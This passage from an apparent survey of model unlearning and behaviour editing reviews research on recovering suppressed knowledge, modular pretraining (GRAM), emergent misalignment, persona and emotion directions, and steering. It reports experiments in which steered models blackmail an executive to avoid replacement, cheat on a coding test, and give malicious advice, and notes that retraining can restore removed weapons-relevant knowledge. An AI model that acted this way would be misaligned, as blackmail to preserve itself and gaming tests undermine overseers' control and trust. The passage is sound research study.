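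The main experiments used a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and three kinds of knowledge from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions relevant to weapons. Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on material it should keep by at most 5 per cent. They then retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. With each method, the model recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so guessing accounts for part of that figure, but not most of it. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25 per cent, accuracy on the years of events was still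 high after retraining.

Suppression explains this much better than deletion does. Unlearning seems to have made one change that affected the whole subject, such as a tendency to answer questions about it wrongly, and practice on any part of the subject reversed that change. Random damage is a less likely explanation. Practice on some words also brought back others in the randomly damaged network of 1986, but by Stone and Jupp's calculation for linear networks, relearning a few hundred items should repair almost none of the random damage to billions of weights.

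Knowledge that the model had learned late was harder to recover after unlearning. Deeb and Roger taught a model randomly generated birthdays in a short extra round of training and then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model recovered less than 35 per cent of its accuracy, not far above what guessing would give. Recent additions may be easier to delete than knowledge from the original training, so tests on invented facts can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

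The retraining test could fail if a model hid each fact separately. To see how well the test works when a model hides only some facts, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to only the first half of a model's layers, until it got 98 per cent right. They then trained only the second half to hide some birthdays and keep others, so the hidden ones must still have been in the weights. Accuracy on these fell to 35 per cent, and retraining restored it to 83 per cent. The test might still miss facts that unlearning had hidden in many different places. It also doesn't work for an ability such as programming, which is hard to divide into independent parts.

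### When other units learn the concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed units instead of training against a subject. They trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text, then ranked the units by how differently each responded to place names and to other words. They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models on the same task.

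In the DistilBERT model, this pruning lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of findings that are correct, from 0.94 to 0.03. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.92. Before pruning, the last layer had the highest share of units that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining, the highest share was two layers earlier. One unit that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and with further training it responded to a mixture of old and new words.

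Unlike self-repair, this recovery needed retraining, and the training texts were full of place names. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any knowledge of place names survived the pruning. Deletion followed by fast relearning would explain the result as well as suppression would. Half of the units remained, which gave the model plenty to build on as it relearned. Lo and colleagues found that the units that took over place names tended to be ones that already responded to similar words, though they warn that the relationship is loose.

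The pruning may also have removed the wrong units. The ranking is relative, so once the top half is removed, some of the remaining units must rank highest, and the last layer had lost the most units. In another model, DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name units lowered the F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.39, whereas pruning the same number of random units halved it. The units that responded most selectively to place names were evidently not the ones that mattered most to this model's performance.

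### Copying the behaviour into a new model

A model can behave as if it had never learned something and still retain the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this by training one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the oracle for texts in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle.

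They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the oracle. It too ended up with nearly the same outputs, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The same happened in arithmetic, where the abilities to remove were multiplication and division. Since the outputs matched in every case, the difference in learning speed must come from the weights, and the model that once knew Korean had only suppressed it.

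This suggests that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, could make unlearning last. Companies already use distillation to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a new model with random weights. The new model learns to do what the old one does, but doesn't pick up the abilities that retraining could bring back in the old one. It resisted relearning much better than the unlearned original, in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The new model also copies the original's defects. RMU had left the arithmetic model only 62 per cent accurate at addition and subtraction, against 80 per cent for MaxEnt, and distillation worked less well after RMU.

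Because training a new model is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the noise's scale. Raising α from 0 to 1 takes the weights from unchanged to pure noise. Distillation from the undamaged copy then restores the useful abilities. More damage made the model harder to retrain on the unwanted material but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. The developer would also need to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

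UNDO comes much closer to deletion than the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. It damages the whole model and rebuilds only what appears in the unlearned model's outputs, so the unwanted knowledge doesn't have to be found first. The loss of general ability was clearer in Gemma 2, a ready-made model with two billion weights, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues repaired the model with only a tiny fraction of the text used in its original training, so a developer with more computing power might lose less.

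### Choosing a place before training

By the time anyone tries to unlearn a subject, training has mixed it into weights that serve many others. A developer who knows in advance what to remove can try to prevent the mixing. Ordinary training lets every text change every weight. In gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, only some weights move, depending on the text. In its simplest form,

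Δwⱼ = −η mⱼ gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient of the error for weight j, η is the size of the step, and the mask mⱼ is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. All the weights still help to process the text. The original version applied its masks to gradients passing through activations, which has a similar but less exact effect.

Cloud and colleagues tried to make a language model represent the word "California" in one chosen number in its residual stream. They trained the model normally except when the next word was "California", when learning could pass through only that number in 13 of the model's 20 layers. The number ended up more closely aligned with "California" than with any other token, and raising it was enough to steer the model towards writing about California. This is close to a local representation, but the next closest tokens included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas",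 so the number didn't stand for California alone. The rest of the model may also have learned about California, since the restriction applied only to predicting the word and only in those layers.

They then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. They chose 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed learning about them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's error by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the units had become important for ordinary text too. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then retrained it on two virology passages. Its error was then 0.18 above the original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 chosen tokens out of the measurement.

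Routing therefore affected related words that nobody had labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved units help predict words about viruses, they also reduce the error on unlabelled texts about viruses, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In every layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP units, of which there were 2,048 or 4,096, for the unwanted subject. Training then followed three rules:

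| Text | During processing | During learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights are zero | Only the other weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All weights change |

Under the second rule, the model trains on ordinary text without using the reserved weights, so deleting them later should do less harm. To remove the subject, the developer sets those weights to zero.

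The researchers tested how much knowledge leaks through unlabelled text by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Less than 1 per cent had leaked into the other weights. Larger models leaked less, but the largest one tested had only 64 million weights.

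Next they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on English Wikipedia, and counted the retraining steps it took to bring the biology back:

| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

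The slow recovery is good evidence that the deleted weights had held most of the biology knowledge. Some of the slowness may reflect a weaker model, since masking made training on general knowledge about 5 per cent less efficient. Shilov and colleagues therefore also retrained a filtered model whose original training they had stopped early, when its general performance matched that of the masked model. In the later stages of retraining, the two models recovered biology knowledge at the same rate.

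### GRAM's removable modules

Selective gradient masking lets a developer keep or delete a model's knowledge of one subject. In July 2026, the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the method, called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. With GRAM, a developer could give a trusted virology laboratory the full model and everyone else the same model without its virology module.

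GRAM adds a small group of extra units, or module, to every MLP layer for each subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the ordinary MLP, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training goes like this:

1. When the text is about virology, the virology module and all the shared weights help to predict it. The module always learns from the text. The shared weights learn from it only some of the time and stay frozen otherwise.
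2. When the text is general, the shared weights always learn. Now and then the program also turns on a random module, so that the model gets used to working with modules present as well as absent.
3. After training, the developer deletes the modules for unwanted subjects or leaves them in place.

The shared weights stayed frozen for 70 per cent of the subject texts in the first experiment and for half of them in the later ones. Freezing them for every subject text isolates each subject better, but the model learns it less well. In a test on children's stories, the model did noticeably worse on the subjects it was supposed to keep if the shared weights never learned from the subject texts. Letting those weights learn from every text left much more of each subject intact after its module was deleted. The model evidently learns a subject better with the help of weights that also serve other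 subjects, so the developer has to decide how much of that benefit to give up in exchange for cleaner deletion.

### Measuring by training time

To compare models, Roland and colleagues convert each model's error into training time. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its error on each subject as training goes on. The compute ratio of another model M on subject i is

CR = Lᵢ⁻¹(error of M) / Lᵢ⁻¹(final error of the ordinary model)

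where Lᵢ⁻¹ gives the number of training steps that the ordinary model needed to reach a certain error. Suppose it trained for 10,000 steps. If the other model predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6.

This doesn't mean it has 60 per cent of the knowledge of virology. A model trained on no virology still predicts many words in a virology paper correctly, because it has learned English and some general science. The fair comparison is with a model whose developer filtered virology out of the training data.

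### Stories with and without aliens

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers trained a model of 26 million weights with modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered stories. One saw none of the four topics, and the others each saw a different one of the four. They also tried MaxEnt on finished models. For LoRA, they trained a model on the other 44 topics, froze it, and added a small set of new weights for each of the four. Finally, they retrained every model on 128 stories from each removed topic.

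| Compute ratio | Other 44 topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column and took one training run instead of five. LoRA had lower scores for removed topics, but it was also worse at stories overall, which may explain part of the difference. MaxEnt's last score shows that the topics came back almost completely, as Deeb and Roger's results would suggest.

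In one sample, a boy called Samuel hears a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it had Samuel see tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model also produced a robot. Both the filtered model and GRAM with the module off could still tell a story about a strange visitor, because they had learned how from other topics.

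### Four fields of real knowledge

The second experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on a more realistic mixture of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four removable fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for specialised software. Each made up about 0.25 per cent of the training text. The general text included scientific papers in the same format, so that a module would have to learn its subject and not just what a paper looks like.

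Deleting a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering the field out of the training data, before and after an attacker tried to restore the knowledge by retraining, and it hardly affected performance on general text. The extra errors were mostly on specialised words, such as "latency" in a sentence about a herpes virus or "fission" in one about nuclear physics. Retraining again undid most of MaxEnt's effect. The attacker had only about half a million tokens per field, and Roland and colleagues expect that with much more data or computing power, even a filtered model would partly recover.

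LoRA did about as well as GRAM here. Both put most of what the model knows about a field in separate weights, which the developer can delete. A separate test found that it made little difference whether those weights were extra units or LoRA's small adjustments to existing ones. LoRA did worse than GRAM when the researchers combined fields. With all four sets of LoRA weights on, the model got worse at everything, while GRAM's modules worked together without loss. GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in any combination, which gives 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a training run for each version.

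The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering throughout, and the compute ratio for removed fields fell as models grew. A likely reason is that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones also learn details found only in texts from the field. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better at the removed fields in absolute terms. Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the attacker's half a million tokens were a smaller share of their original training data. The researchers ran each method only once at the two largest sizes.

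### Half the labels missing

Filtering requires someone to recognise the unwanted texts, and the model learns the subject from any they miss. To test this, the researchers removed half of the labels in a 400-million-weight version of the experiment. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled texts as general, while GRAM turned on every module for those texts and allowed training to update all the weights.

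The compute ratio for removed fields was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering or LoRA. On general text, GRAM was slightly worse than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain GRAM's advantage on removed fields. In this explanation, the virology module learned virology from the labelled half of the virology texts, so it also did much of the learning from the unlabelled half. The researchers haven't tested this directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language. The module might not absorb such text if no labelled text resembled it.

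### Models with few connections

Another approach makes the whole network easier to take apart, without requiring anyone to specify subjects in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each unit had few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar error on general text. Disabling a circuit badly impaired performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

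*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in models with most of their weights at zero, a large fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But the sparse models have only some of the language ability of ordinary ones. At a given size they predict text less well, so they have to be larger to match an ordinary model.

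Sparse training also leaves an editor with more work than GRAM does. It makes circuits smaller, but the editor still has to find the right one and check which other tasks use it. The OpenAI researchers have begun to train sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary model. If the bridges work well, an editor might find a concept in the sparse model, where it is easier to read, and then change it in the more useful ordinary model.

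### Fields and concepts

GRAM's developers have to choose the subjects before training and label at least some of the texts. If they later discover that some other knowledge is dangerous, it will already be in the shared weights, and they will have to use unlearning or train a new model. Nobody has yet tested how the modules are affected by instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it might spread a subject back into the shared weights. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, not whether someone could use them to cause harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's production models use GRAM and that they may never.

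Deleting a module doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering, and they regard the method as one safeguard among several.

The greatest difficulty is knowledge that overlaps with what the model should keep. Much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing the dangerous knowledge may unavoidably damage the ordinary knowledge, and hope only that routing reduces the damage. Virology was a favourable case because most of it is in specialised papers that a program can label. Some methods have smaller targets, such as individual facts. Roland and colleagues report that Ghosal and colleagues developed a method in 2026 that confines many individual facts to removable weights, but tested it at only one model size.

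A concept such as Paris would be harder to isolate than a field or a fact. A developer could label travel guides and histories of the city, but the model would also learn about Paris from novels, football reports and recipes. Routing the word "Paris" would catch those mentions, but it might also draw in London and Rome, as routing "California" drew in Oregon and Texas. For a concept such as "city" or "cause", the labels would cover a large part of all text. If the shared weights stayed frozen for that much of the training, the module would have to hold most of the model's knowledge, and deleting it would leave the model with very little.

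## Changing character traits and goals

Honesty and caution can affect a model's answers on any subject, so a developer can't collect the relevant texts and route them to a removable module. Deleting information would also be the wrong aim, because a model may need detailed information about fraud to help people avoid it. Changing a model's character requires changing how it uses information, which would be much easier if a few parts of the model controlled its behavior on every subject.

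### Retargeting the search

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to change a model's goal directly. The plan in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept of the goal it ought to have, such as doing what the user intends.
2. Find the internal process with which the model searches for ways to reach its goals.
3. Rewire that process so that it works towards the concept from step 1.

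This assumes the model contains a general search process that can take different goals as input. It also assumes the model's concepts roughly match people's, because minds that learn from the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts. If both assumptions hold, developers would no longer have to hope training had produced the right goal. They would still have to choose the goal, and Wentworth warns that giving a superintelligent system a slightly wrong one could be disastrous.

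In the comments on the proposal, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that such a search process would exist. No model can compare every possible plan. Whether it compares ten plans or a million, how it came up with them matters most, and editing only the final choice does not change that process. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which gets much of its strength from shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win. Those shortcuts would be useless if someone gave it the new goal of having as many pawns as possible.

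Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to a place roughly indicates how long it takes to get there, whatever the destination. Shah eventually agreed that a model could be built to allow retargeting, but still expected real systems to rely mostly on habits suited to their training. Neither had evidence from a trained model, so the exchange clarifies what an experiment would have to find but not whether it would find it.

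The other assumption could fail even if the model has the right concept. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that a model learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. Its concept of what people value might therefore be too vague to serve as a goal.

### The cheese in the maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to redirect a small network, with 3.5 million weights, that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close, so it seemed to have at least two goals and to pursue one or the other depending on the situation.

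One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 units that forms a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced these 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

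They then raised one of the layer's 32,768 activations, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led straight to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target.

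The experiment supports only part of Wentworth's plan. The researchers found where the network represents the cheese, and changing that representation changed the network's route. But this is closer to moving the cheese than to giving the network a new goal, and they did not identify a separate search process. They also computed a direction for the cheese by comparing activations with and without the cheese present. Subtracting this direction made the network largely ignore the cheese, while adding it had no effect. A similar direction for the corner had an effect when added but not when subtracted.

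Similar methods can change how language models behave. Much of the interest in using them on character traits comes from an unexpected result of ordinary training.

### Insecure code and bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 per cent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 per cent of its answers to a wider set of 48. Another AI model judged the answers, and incoherent ones did not count.

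*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples had the same flaws as the code that caused the effect, so the flaws alone could not explain it. The two sets of examples differed in the apparent intention of whoever wrote the answer.

Wrong advice can have the same effect as bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi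 scheme. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it can't simply be a loss of that training.

When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion weights, the educational control did not produce less misalignment. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on educational code. The effect of apparent intention may therefore depend on the model, or be too small to detect when so few answers are misaligned.

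Training a network on flawed answers about code might change its behavior on other subjects for the same reason that training it on facts about chimpanzees also changes its predictions about gorillas. A flawed answer about code could come from someone who is careless only about code or someone who is careless about everything, and training on such answers may strengthen both patterns.

### The toxic persona

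Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, to find out what had changed inside the model. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after training on bad answers, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

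Their explanation is that the model had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Making a malicious character more active is an easy way to make bad answers more likely, so training does that, which also brings out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62 per cent of a normal model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. When they looked for web pages related to these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

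A model uses the same features for character across subjects, so training it on a few thousand bad answers about code can affect its medical advice, and changing a single direction can improve its answers on many subjects at once. If the model had separate weights for honesty in each subject, training on bad code would not affect its medical advice, but an editor would have to correct each subject separately to make it more honest.

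Nadaf tested whether the shared structure exists before the bad training. The model processed the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer's words were identical, the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker. For each of four subjects, including code and medicine, Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Adding the shared directions to a model without the bad training made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

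Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without it spreading. The intervention may have stopped the model from representing a reckless speaker at all.

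### How much is shared?

There is probably no single direction for bad character. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not give more factually wrong answers, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase wrong answers. The mix of bad behaviours also varied with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour.

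An editor who has a direction that works on one model needs to test it again on another, even if both started as the same model. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared directions from models that had become misaligned through different training data, and found that most pairs were similar, with a cosine above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes this result and reports an exception, using one copy of Olmo 3.1 trained on insecure code and another trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's misalignment direction made that model behave better, but removing the same direction from the code model made it behave worse.

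Similar directions may also come from different parts of the network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier work did not establish whether the same attention heads cause misalignment in models trained on different data.

### Keeping a model in character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents a model's normal character. They had three open models answer questions as themselves and in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It closely matched the main way the roles differed. Steering a model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to claim to be someone else.

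Models can also drift along this axis during a conversation. A simulated user in distress told a Llama model that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model, by then far from its usual position, encouraged them. Lu and colleagues prevent such drift by setting a minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual stream, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 3 and the activations score 1 along the axis, the formula adds 2v to raise the score to 3, but it leaves a score of 5 unchanged. With this minimum, the Llama model recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

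Applying the minimum in several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that ask a model to play a harmful role. Scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a good result for such a simple change, but the researchers chose the layers and the minimum by their results on these tests, so the trade-off could be worse on new ones. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums based on English answers did not carry over to other languages.

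### Desperate and calm

Directions for emotions can also affect behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting directions responded to situations as well as to emotional words, and to the emotions of users and fictional characters. The directions don't imply that the model feels anything.

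In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails which revealed that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write code that added up lists of numbers faster than any honest solution could. The lists in the test were evenly spaced, so the model could cheat with a formula that would give wrong answers for other lists. The researchers steered it with a push equal to 5 per cent of the residual stream's usual length:

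| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Still, the same two directions had large effects on two very different kinds of misconduct. Steering towards "desperate" could also make the model cheat without any sign of desperation in its writing, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

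Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who were wrong. When a user said that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally disagreed politely, but when steered towards "loving" it called this a gift. Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsh.

A model's behaviour can also get worse while a single measure of it improves. Pushing the model strongly towards "angry" made it blackmail less often, partly because it told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

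Ordinary training can shift many emotion directions together. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. After training, directions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active just before the model answered, while "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. The changes were similar for neutral and upsetting questions (correlation 0.90). Training that discouraged flattery and hostility may have made the model more subdued in general.

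### Preventing a trait during training

Subtracting a trait's direction while a model runs has to be repeated every time someone uses the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which affects the weights instead. If some training examples are useful but would also make a model sycophantic, they add the direction for sycophancy during training and remove it afterwards.

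Adding the unwanted trait through steering during training can keep the model from acquiring it, because training changes weights only as much as is needed to fit the examples. As a simplified example, suppose fitting the examples requires a sycophancy level of 5 and the model starts at 0. If steering supplies the 5, the weights can stay as they are, and the level returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering instead subtracts 5, the weights have to supply 10. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation, though they ran each version only once.

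Preventative steering had seemed safe because models kept their scores on a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured how often models complied with harmful requests. They trained three models on examples that encouraged hallucination (making things up) and steered with increasing strength. These are the results without steering and at the greatest strength:

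| | Complied with harmful requests, unsteered | Complied, steered | Hallucination score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering, the trait scores after training were between 89 and 100 per cent, so steering changed the models' response to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength increased, so they did not reveal this side effect. The side effect was welcome here, and much of it may have come from restoring refusals that training on the hallucination examples seems to have weakened.

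With sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and less consistent. Llama's compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on one test of harmful requests and fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent on another. In the larger Qwen model, compliance ended where it started on the first test but rose from 42 to 59 per cent on the second. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes may be due to chance. The large ones show that a developer can't judge a change to one trait by testing only that trait and general knowledge.

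### Does the change last?

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. But in a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to normal, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. We would expect this from the chimpanzee example. Good health advice is evidence against carelessness in general but not against carelessness about code, so training on it corrects the general pattern and leaves much of the specific one.

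*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that rapid recovery from misalignment can be partly an illusion. The experimenters also reversed misalignment with very few good examples, but most of the effect came from a difference in answer length in the training data. After correcting for length, they could repeatedly misalign and realign a model.

Cutting the trait out of the weights after training has been less successful. In one of Nadaf's tests, the persona directions accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the change that bad training had made to the weights, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. In another, Nadaf edited the weights to stop them writing along those directions, then added the directions back to the activations. Misalignment returned at the same steering strength as in an unedited model. All these edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight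 changes, and that method may have picked the wrong weights. As with causal tracing, finding where a concept appears in a model's activations did not show which weights to change.
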